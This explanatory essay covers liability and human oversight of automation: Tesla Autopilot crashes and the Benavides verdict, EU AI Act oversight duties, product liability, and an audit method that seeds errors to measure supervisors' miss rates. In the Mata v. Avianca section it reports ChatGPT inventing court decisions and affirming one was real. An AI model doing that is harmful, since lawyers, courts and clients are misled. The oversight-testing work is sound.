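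NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had received the remedy by the end of 2025. That completion rate is excellent, but it measures only delivery of the software. On the day NHTSA closed its first inquiry, it opened a second into whether drivers now watched the road.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives reasons to doubt the remedy. NHTSA knew of 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars, and its preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner chose to switch it on, and the driver could easily switch it off again, so it depended on the judgement of the person whose lapses it was supposed to correct.

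The 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed, since even a remedy that prevented most crashes would leave some. The tests are more informative because they give direct evidence that the update left a gap, although in only one condition. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes NHTSA as unable to find any difference between when warnings began before and after the update with the camera obscured. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

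### The Benavides verdict

A recall does not decide whether an injured person will win compensation. The 1975 court said that the rules on fault in damages claims do not control the meaning of "defect" in recall law, and a jury in a damages case has to consider one crash rather than hundreds.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes such a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles per hour when Autopilot would have held it to 45. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. The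 car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake.

Tesla argued that drivers knew they had to stay attentive. Each time McGee switched on the automatic steering, the car displayed a message telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual said the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, with "a fully attentive driver". About a minute before the crash, the car also displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. McGee accepted that watching for stop signs was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and "was caused by a distracted driver".

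The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed Autopilot to run on a road it was not meant for and had done too little about drivers who stopped watching. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and then continue using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

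The strikeouts suggest that McGee was a worse supervisor than most, which points to individual error. But they also show that the car repeatedly detected his inattention and then let him continue, which supports finding a defect. The 2023 recall included a suspension for this behaviour, so a stronger response was feasible by then, though that does not prove it was feasible in 2019.

Judge Beth Bloom sent the design and warning claims to a jury. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that she reasoned McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to prevent the collision. She also thought the risks might be hard to find in a manual that drivers read on the car's touchscreen. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, she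 held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. According to Michigan Public (2025), the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla argued that a pre-trial agreement capped its total bill at $172 million.

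The verdict may not survive appeal. Bloom upheld it in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

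Other decisions have favored Tesla. In a trial over an earlier fatal crash, the jury sided with the company, which said that the driver had been drinking and that nothing showed Autopilot was on (Fortune, 2023). In 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over a different crash involving Autopilot, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse.

### Does blaming the design excuse the driver?

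One objection to blaming the design is that it weakens personal responsibility, because a careless driver can point to the manufacturer. Several business groups supported Tesla's appeal on other grounds, saying that the verdict departs from settled Florida law and will deter innovation. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because reckless people can misuse it. Almost any safety feature might encourage somebody to take risks, and a manufacturer that has to pay whenever this happens is in effect insuring its most reckless customers. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

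In that finding, the jury also assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as Tesla, and the plaintiffs had already sued him separately and settled. A driver can have a legal duty to watch the road while the manufacturer has a duty to expect that some drivers won't. The 1975 ruling also limits the manufacturer's duty. Setting the car going and climbing into the back seat is much closer to the 12,000-pound load than glancing down at a phone is.

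The Chamber's argument about incentives is harder to answer. The plaintiffs argued that a car with Autopilot needs the extra safeguards, but not that every car does. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its liability by offering no driver assistance, and if such features prevent more crashes than they cause, people would die as a result. The proposed safeguards could also cause crashes, because a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. These are good reasons to require evidence of a safeguard's overall effect, as the redesign test does, but weaker reasons to reject a limit on where Autopilot works, since that leaves the feature available on the roads it was built for.

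The Chamber also warns against judging the design in hindsight, because location limits, driver-facing cameras and braking for off-road hazards were not standard in 2019. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product. But some of the relevant evidence predates the crash. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. The NTSB later listed both subjects among the main safety issues it found in four crashes of automated vehicles.

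Causation is the weakest part of the case against Tesla. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, and that switching the system off would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. The 467 crashes NHTSA identified are better evidence of a design weakness in Autopilot than McGee's crash, even though his led to the $243 million verdict.

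### The AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to "providers", who develop a system or have it developed under their own name, and to deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight must reduce the risks that remain in normal use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

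If the CT tool's instructions require a radiologist to examine every scan, accepting its scores without doing so is arguably misuse of this kind. It is also predictable after the tool has given four hundred correct scores. The provider could not then rely on the instruction alone to meet its responsibility.

Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone does not reliably prevent that bias. The article does not set an acceptable miss rate or require anyone to measure the miss rate.

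Article 26 covers the deployer. The main duties compare as follows, with liability for injuries added in the last row:

| | Provider or manufacturer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Builds in oversight measures, or specifies those the deployer must take | Assigns supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Instructions | Explains the system's limits and how to oversee it | Follows the instructions |
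| During use | Monitors performance and corrects a system that breaks the rules | Monitors the system, and suspends it and informs the provider if it poses a risk |
| If someone is injured | Pays for harm caused by a defective product, even without fault | Usually pays only if it was at fault under national law |

In the X-ray examples, the manufacturer that displayed the same "no fracture" for necks and wrists would have a problem under Article 14, and the hospital that gave one radiologist two hours for 90 images would have one under Article 26. Article 26 does not mention time, but a supervisor with 80 seconds for a task that needs three minutes does not seem to have the "necessary support".

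These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, an investigator can use Article 14 as a description of good oversight but not as a rule that someone has broken.

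### Liability for products sold from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 directive still covers products put on the market before that date.

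A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The directive's preamble says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. It also says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Both points support a claim by a patient whose radiologist stopped checking a reliable tool.

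Suppose the CT tool wrongly scores a scan as clear, the radiologist accepts the score and the patient is injured. If the tool was defective, the radiologist's failure does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because Article 13 keeps the manufacturer's liability the same when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the radiologist or their employer. The court may reduce the award only if the patient was also at fault. In the Florida case, by contrast, the jury's split of responsibility left Tesla owing only a third of the compensation.

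The patient still has to prove the defect, and one wrong score may not be enough. Even an accurate tool makes some errors, and people may not be entitled to expect otherwise. Evidence that radiologists at many hospitals missed the same kind of error, and missed fewer with a different display, would be much stronger. Courts must also consider any recall, though the preamble says that a recall does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective.

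The directive also requires a court to presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a tool that people cannot effectively oversee might fall under this rule. A court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its tests of supervisors.

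The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. If the reviewers at the imaginary insurance company let an AI system wrongly reject a claim, the customer would have to rely on other laws. A hospital that merely uses a defective tool is not normally liable under the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against deployers depend mainly on each country's own rules.

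### Lawyers who file invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a law firm filed a brief that relied on six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of its lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and relied on its answer that it was. Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they kept defending the decisions after the court and the other side questioned them. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry and remains responsible for that inquiry when using AI.

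Many other lawyers have since made the same error. By mid-2026, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than a thousand decisions around the world that dealt with AI-invented material, many of them involving people who had no lawyer. Judges still expect lawyers to check for such material. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were too weak a deterrent, removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar.

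There is a good case for this strictness. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database that is independent of the AI. If each check takes two minutes, a brief with 30 citations takes an hour. The lawyer chose to use the tool, can delete anything it wrote and can usually ask for more time. Clients, opponents and judges depend on the check and are harmed when it does not happen. If "the AI made it up" were an excuse, lawyers would have less reason to check.

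On these facts, a large number of failures does not mean the same thing as it did with Autopilot. A driver has to notice a rare hazard within seconds, after hours in which watching made no difference, whereas a lawyer has a short list of things to verify and can do so at any time before filing. The lawyer also had access to the information and the authority to act on it. And a count of a thousand cases leaves out the lawyers who used AI and checked its work properly.

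The sanctions still do not settle whether the tool was badly designed. The company that made it is not usually a party to the case, and the judge does not need to decide the question. A drafting tool could automatically look up every citation and mark the ones it cannot find. This would catch many invented citations, though not real decisions that the AI had misdescribed. Citing an invented case can therefore be both the lawyer's error and one induced by the tool's design, and punishing the lawyer does not correct the design.

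### When the supervisor absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes the danger of relying on the person at the end of the process. Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

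One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. Under the information test, the design is responsible for the operators' error because the panel did not show the valve's actual position, which they needed to know.

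An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had left one person to watch for hazards alone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had some control and was at fault for looking away, but the criminal case dealt only with that lapse and not with the arrangements that made it so dangerous.

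Elish explains how people can be blamed for failures they had little control over. That does not mean everyone who is blamed lacked control, and the lawyer who never opened a legal database is a poor example of a crumple zone. To tell whether someone lacked control, a court or an employer has to establish what the person could have known, how much time they had and what they were able to change. A duty to check is fair if a competent person could have carried it out in those circumstances.

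Suppose a partner at a law firm gives a junior lawyer an AI-drafted brief with 150 citations and an hour to check it. At two minutes per citation, the job needs five hours. If an invented case gets through, the junior has missed it, but the partner made a proper check impossible. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with two cases of false citations, in one of which 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court warned the lawyers about their personal duties, but it also said that guidance to the profession was not enough, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures to prevent such errors.

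## How should an audit of an AI deployment use this evidence?

An organisation also needs to check whether its measures against missed AI errors work, preferably before anyone is hurt. An audit can do this by adapting the methods of device testing. Applying those methods to AI oversight is mostly an inference, but parts of the approach already appear in guidance on AI. *Human review* is part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 of the AI Act. Gaube and colleagues offer auditors a template for documenting oversight, developed from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

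An audit built on these sources would have seven steps:

| Step | What existing guidance says | What the audit adds by inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the critical oversight tasks | FDA: list the tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly | Treats noticing each kind of dangerous AI error as a task |
| 2. State the assumed miss rate | ICO: document tolerances for the AI's errors | Sets a tolerance for the supervisors' misses too |
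| 3. Test with seeded errors | AESIA: use deliberate errors in test environments | Also uses them in live work, if none can escape |
| 4. Log what supervisors do | ICO: log overrides and the reasons. FDA: record close calls | Adds misses and the number of errors each person faced |
| 5. Find root causes | FDA: combine observation with interviews | Separates the maker, the deployer and individuals |
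| 6. Change the design or the work | FDA: prefer design changes to instructions | Counts staffing and workload as part of the design |
| 7. Test again | FDA: retest whatever the change affects | Retests after a model update even if the screen is the same |

### The tasks and the assumed miss rate

Suppose a hospital group uses a general-purpose language model to draft the list of medicines that each patient takes home. Twenty pharmacists check the drafts. The model writes 10,000 lists a month, and 2% of them, or 200, contain a serious error.

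An instruction to "check the list" is too vague to test. The auditor could divide it into noticing a wrong dose and noticing that a medicine is missing, since people may be good at one and bad at the other. For each task, the auditor records who does it, what information they have and whether they can stop the list from going out. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, they wrote down the roles and found a risk that responsibility would be spread unclearly between its two official overseers.

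The auditor should also look for outputs that nobody properly examines. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that employers who automate recruitment took an inconsistent approach to human review. A hiring manager might weigh a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject a low-scoring candidate with a click. If an auditor seeded errors only among the successful candidates, the managers could do well on the test while routinely rejecting good applicants.

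The next step is to examine the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. Any safety case that relies on supervisors depends on an assumed miss rate, even if it doesn't give a number. Suppose the hospital group decides that at most ten seriously wrong lists a month may reach patients. With 200 errors a month, the pharmacists can miss no more than 5%. The group should write this figure down before the test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) warns that otherwise an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the "best possible" one.

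### Seeding errors in live work

Airports already measure how well security officers detect prohibited items during normal work. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of these items into the images of real bags and record whether the officer notices. The UK regulates this practice for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* by QinetiQ, a contractor that has supported the practice for over 20 years. The officers search the images themselves rather than check an AI's answers, but an audit can use the same method to measure how well people catch an AI's errors.

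AESIA is more cautious. It suggests that the provider build a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and that the deployer use it to test and train supervisors. AESIA would restrict the mode to test environments because using it in production could cause a real error.

That danger is serious, but it depends on whether a seeded error can have effects outside the test. A fictional knife exists only in the X-ray image, but a wrong medicines list could reach a patient, so the software has to restore the correct version as soon as the pharmacist approves the altered one. The hospital should first test this mechanism with harmless changes, such as a different font. If it can't make the mechanism reliable, or if staff act on an output immediately, as in an emergency, it should run the audit's test in a simulation instead.

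In the example, the auditor seeds 100 errors over four months. Half are wrong doses and half are missing medicines, all modelled on errors the AI has made. Each pharmacist gets five.

Seeding also changes the miss rate it is meant to measure, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Airports use inserted images partly to counter this. Twenty-five seeded errors a month raise the error rate in the lists the pharmacists check from 2% to about 2.25%, which probably makes little difference. If the AI made only one error in 10,000 lists, the same 25 would make errors 26 times as common, and the pharmacists might become far more alert. The result would then apply to normal work only if the hospital kept seeding at that rate permanently.

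### What 30 misses in 100 mean

The pharmacists miss 30 of the 100 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 22% to 40%. If the pharmacists miss real errors at the same rate, about 60 wrong lists (range 44 to 79) reach patients each month.

The range should be wider because the AI's 2% error rate is also an estimate. Suppose it comes from an independent check of 1,000 drafts that found 20 errors. Allowing for both sources of uncertainty, between about 35 and 100 wrong lists get through each month. Even 35 is more than three times what the hospital group said it could accept.

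The hospital's ordinary log would not have shown this. If the pharmacists caught every error and changed nothing else, they would override 2% of the drafts. With a 30% miss rate, they override 1.4%. Nobody could tell from that rate whether the pharmacists were missing errors or the AI was making fewer of them. The log therefore needs to link each override to the AI's draft, the final list, the time spent and the version of the model. It should also record close calls, such as when a pharmacist approves a list and then recalls it before the patient leaves.

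The auditor must also check what happens to correct drafts. The pharmacists catch about 140 errors a month, but they also handle 9,800 correct lists. If they wrongly changed 1.4% of those, they would introduce about as many errors as they removed. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding kind of effectiveness requires people both to correct the AI's errors and to trust it when it is right.

### Finding the cause

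The pharmacists missed 24 of the 50 missing medicines but only 6 of the 50 wrong doses. A wrong dose is visible in the draft, but to notice a missing medicine, a pharmacist has to open the hospital's prescribing record in another window. Several said in interviews that they skip this when the queue is long.

Gaube and colleagues provide useful questions for this stage. Did supervisors have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly? Did they have the authority and skill to act, and was a suitable intervention available in time? Here the first question already reveals a problem, because the information was not on the screen.

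The auditor should test whether supervisors can act on the system's output, not rely on their job descriptions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's interventions by default. Tracing some rejected drafts through to the patients would show whether they receive the corrected lists.

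### Maker, deployer or individual?

Each finding needs a different comparison.

| Finding against | Evidence it needs | What this could look like in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Supervisors miss the same errors at sites with different staffing, and fewer of them after a feasible change to the product | Pharmacists at several hospital groups overlook missing medicines, and catch more when the record is on the same screen |
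| The deployer | Supervisors with the same product miss fewer errors when they have more time, better training or different settings | The product already offers the combined screen, but this hospital group switched it off |
| An individual | Comparable colleagues catch the same errors with the same tool, training and workload, over enough trials | One pharmacist keeps missing errors that nearly all the others catch, even after a change of shift |

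The maker and the deployer can both be responsible. If the maker sold the product without the combined screen and the hospital gave the pharmacists too little time, the audit should report two findings and test a remedy for each.

Airport data show how seeded errors can reveal a problem with the work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' performance began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The share of prohibited items detected dropped by 2% and then fell faster as the shift went on. If detection falls with time on shift across the whole group, retraining the worst performers is unlikely to be the main solution. Shorter shifts may help. EU rules already limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that little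 is known about how performance changes over time.

A finding against an individual needs the most data. Suppose one pharmacist misses four of five seeded errors. If every pharmacist had the same 30% chance of missing each error, a given pharmacist would miss at least four about 3% of the time. But with 20 pharmacists, the chance that at least one of them would is 46%. Five trials per pharmacist can therefore support a conclusion about the group but not about its worst member. For airports, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends aggregating the data, using a large and representative library of items, and allowing for difficulty, such as how cluttered a bag is.

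Even a reliable difference between people may not justify blame. Sterz and colleagues say an effective supervisor needs four things, three of which (power, knowledge and self-control) also make the supervisor morally responsible. In their example, someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles lacks the necessary self-control through no fault of their own, because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. An auditor should therefore establish that the supervisor had all three before reporting an individual error as a matter for discipline.

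If the finding against an individual holds, the hospital also has to deal with that person's earlier decisions. The ICO recommends a process for reviewing or overturning decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer".

### Changing the work and testing again

The hospital group considers two remedies. The first is a training session on the AI's typical mistakes. Suppose it would cut the miss rate from 30% to 25%, leaving 50 wrong lists a month. The second is a new screen that shows the prescribing record beside the draft. Suppose that would cut the miss rate to 10%, leaving 20.

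In a second round of 100 seeded errors, a fall from 30 misses to 10 after the redesign would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but a fall from 30 to 25 after training could easily happen with no real change. The auditor would need about 1,250 seeded errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall, compared with about 60 for the larger one. A hospital that claims a small benefit from training will therefore struggle to prove it, and most of the misses would remain even if the benefit were real.

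The second round needs new errors of similar difficulty, since the pharmacists may remember the old ones. Randomly assigning pharmacists to the two screens would again give the fairest comparison.

For a device modified because of known problems, FDA also suggests showing participants the old and new designs together. Testers ask whether the new design is better, how well it would prevent the error, and whether it could cause other problems. A pharmacist might point out that the combined screen pushes the patient's allergies out of view. The seeded errors would not reveal that problem unless some of them involved allergies.

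### When to stop relying on supervisors

The redesign still leaves 20 wrong lists a month, twice the limit. If the hospital group has no other feasible way to improve the pharmacists' checking, its safety case can no longer depend on that checking alone.

One option is to compare each draft automatically with the prescribing record. If this check blocked 80% of the wrong drafts, 40 would reach the pharmacists each month. If the pharmacists missed 10% of those, four would get through. But the remaining errors would be rarer and perhaps harder to spot. If the miss rate rose to 25%, ten would get through, which only just meets the limit. The hospital has to test the check and the pharmacists together, because multiplying their old, separate rates could underestimate how many errors get through.

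In other cases, the auditor can reach the same conclusion without a long test. Human oversight cannot be the main safeguard if the system acts before a person could respond, or if nobody could recognise the error from the available information. It is also a poor choice if a proper check takes as long as doing the task without AI, because the deployer will be under constant pressure to cut the checks short.

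If the hospital stops relying on supervisors, it could limit the AI to patients with simple prescriptions or go back to writing the lists by hand, rather than let the AI run alone. The ICO suggests preparing such a fallback in advance and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the AI. The safety case could usefully consider what would happen if supervisors caught nothing. In the example, 200 seriously wrong lists would reach patients every month, so the hospital needs another safeguard or a restriction. If the errors were only spelling mistakes, the hospital might reasonably drop the check.

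### How current frameworks compare

Langer and colleagues place methods for assessing oversight on a scale from checklists to experiments. Their sample checklist covers whether supervisors have learned about automation bias, have had adequate training and can use a stop button. The hospital group in the example could tick every box and still have a 30% miss rate. Experiments test whether supervisors catch errors, but they need time and expertise, and their results may not apply to another workplace.

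They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This is too lenient for critical tasks, because the checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A basic test also doesn't have to take long. If each of the 100 seeded errors takes 15 minutes to prepare and three minutes to review, the total is 30 hours. Checking 1,000 drafts independently, at three minutes each, adds another 50 hours. Those 80 hours are modest for a system that writes 120,000 lists a year, although a small business with one AI tool might struggle to spare them.

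In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published a checklist on human intervention. EDPS (2026) says that how well oversight works depends significantly on its design and implementation, and that high-risk uses need more formal and fail-safe processes. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist is addressed to EU institutions but is also useful to companies.

The Dagstuhl framework by Gaube and colleagues extends oversight beyond the person who checks individual outputs. It includes a "systemic" layer, where people watch for trends and can have the AI retrained, and a "compliance" layer, where they enforce legal and contractual duties. A pharmacist who sees that a medicine is missing from one list can correct that list, but someone also has to notice when the AI keeps omitting the same medicine. An auditor could test this by removing the same medicine from several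 lists and recording whether any pharmacist reports a pattern and whether anyone responds.

The framework defines effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, but doesn't say how to measure it. A miss rate is an incomplete measure because a missing vitamin counts the same as a missing blood thinner unless the auditor separates misses by severity. It also doesn't show whether supervisors can take over when the AI stops working, which Gaube and colleagues count as another form of effective oversight. The hospital could test that by switching off the AI for an afternoon, with extra staff available, and checking the lists that the pharmacists write themselves.

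Formal standards are still in preparation. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight. Its clauses cover overload, reaction times, testing for automation bias, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and limits on residual risk when the deployer carries out the oversight measures. The public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026. A separate international guide, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February.

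The law may also make some audit findings harder to act on. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. An auditor who finds that a hospital's workload caused the oversight failures may therefore have good evidence but a less specific rule to cite.

### Supervisors may recognise the seeded errors

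Clumsy fakes are easy to catch, and pharmacists may warn one another about them. Either would make the measured miss rate too low, so a high rate is still a bad result, but a low rate needs checking.

The independent check of real drafts can help show whether the seeded errors were realistic. Suppose the pharmacists had missed 12 (60%) of the 20 real errors it found, compared with 30% of the seeded ones. That gap would be large enough to suggest that the seeded errors were too easy or too recognisable. Six misses would be reassuring, though the true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

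The hospital should tell the pharmacists that it seeds errors, but not when or where. Secret tests could damage trust, and staff would eventually find out. The ICO lists a different kind of covert test as an option, a "mystery shopping" exercise that gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This seems designed to test whether reviewers keep to a sound judgement under pressure, which is useful to know but different from whether they notice errors.

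### Firms may stop recording misses

A log of missed errors can embarrass a company or help someone sue it. Managers may respond by recording fewer misses, testing reviewers with errors that are easier to catch, or ending the tests.

Seeding makes the first of these harder because the auditor knows how many errors were planted. Each one must be recorded as caught, missed or never reached. If the auditor planted 100 and the company reports 60 caught and 10 missed, the company has to explain the other 30. An outside auditor should also choose the errors, and the software should log the outcomes automatically.

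Regulators and insurers can help by judging a company more harshly for a missing test than for a high miss rate it is working to reduce. Managers should avoid ranking people by their misses. A pharmacist who fears a low score can improve it by rejecting every doubtful draft, and patients would then wait longer to go home.

### The software changes between tests

A test result applies to one combination of model, screen, staff and workload. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat the tests, and whether an update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. An annual test would be of little use for a model that its maker updates every few weeks.

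The hospital could instead keep seeding 25 errors a month after the redesign and investigate whenever the pharmacists miss six or more. If the true miss rate stays at 10%, this would raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If an update pushed the rate up to 30%, the hospital would have about an 81% chance of noticing within the first month. A rise to 15% would have only a 16% chance of raising an alarm each month and would probably go unnoticed for some time, so the hospital should also check the running total of misses.

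Monthly seeding can't replace a test before a major update, because patients would be exposed to the updated system while the evidence accumulated. The hospital also needs its supplier to announce updates. If a cloud service changes the model without notice, the hospital may see misses rise without being able to identify the cause.

### A general-purpose model has no single task

FDA's method starts from a device's intended users, uses and surroundings. The maker of a general-purpose language model cannot list every critical task, because customers use the same model for medication lists, legal letters and computer code. A test of pharmacists provides almost no evidence of how well lawyers would catch the model's mistakes.

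The method still works for a particular deployment, because an auditor can test the one task, group of supervisors and screen that the hospital group has chosen. But it is harder to decide which company the finding applies to, because the "maker" may be two companies, one that trained the model and one that built the drafting product around it. The missing prescribing record is a fault in the product. A finding against the company that trained the model would need evidence from several unrelated products, for example that the model omits medicines in all of them without indicating uncertainty.

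A deployment can also be open-ended, as when a hospital gives all its staff an AI assistant to use as they like. The auditor could sample 1,000 requests, sort them by the harm a wrong answer could do, and test supervision of the most dangerous uses. But if a particular dangerous use makes up one request in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample will not include it. The hospital should therefore block or restrict the dangerous uses it can foresee until it has tested them, even if none appear in the sample.

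Some failures are difficult to seed. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, so an auditor may be unable to say which outputs are errors. When several AI agents interact, the danger may come from a combination of steps that each look harmless. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight of such systems may be infeasible and that the systems may need guardrails set up before deployment. An auditor can test those guardrails by seeding forbidden actions in a test copy of the system and counting how many are blocked, without assuming that a person would stop the rest.
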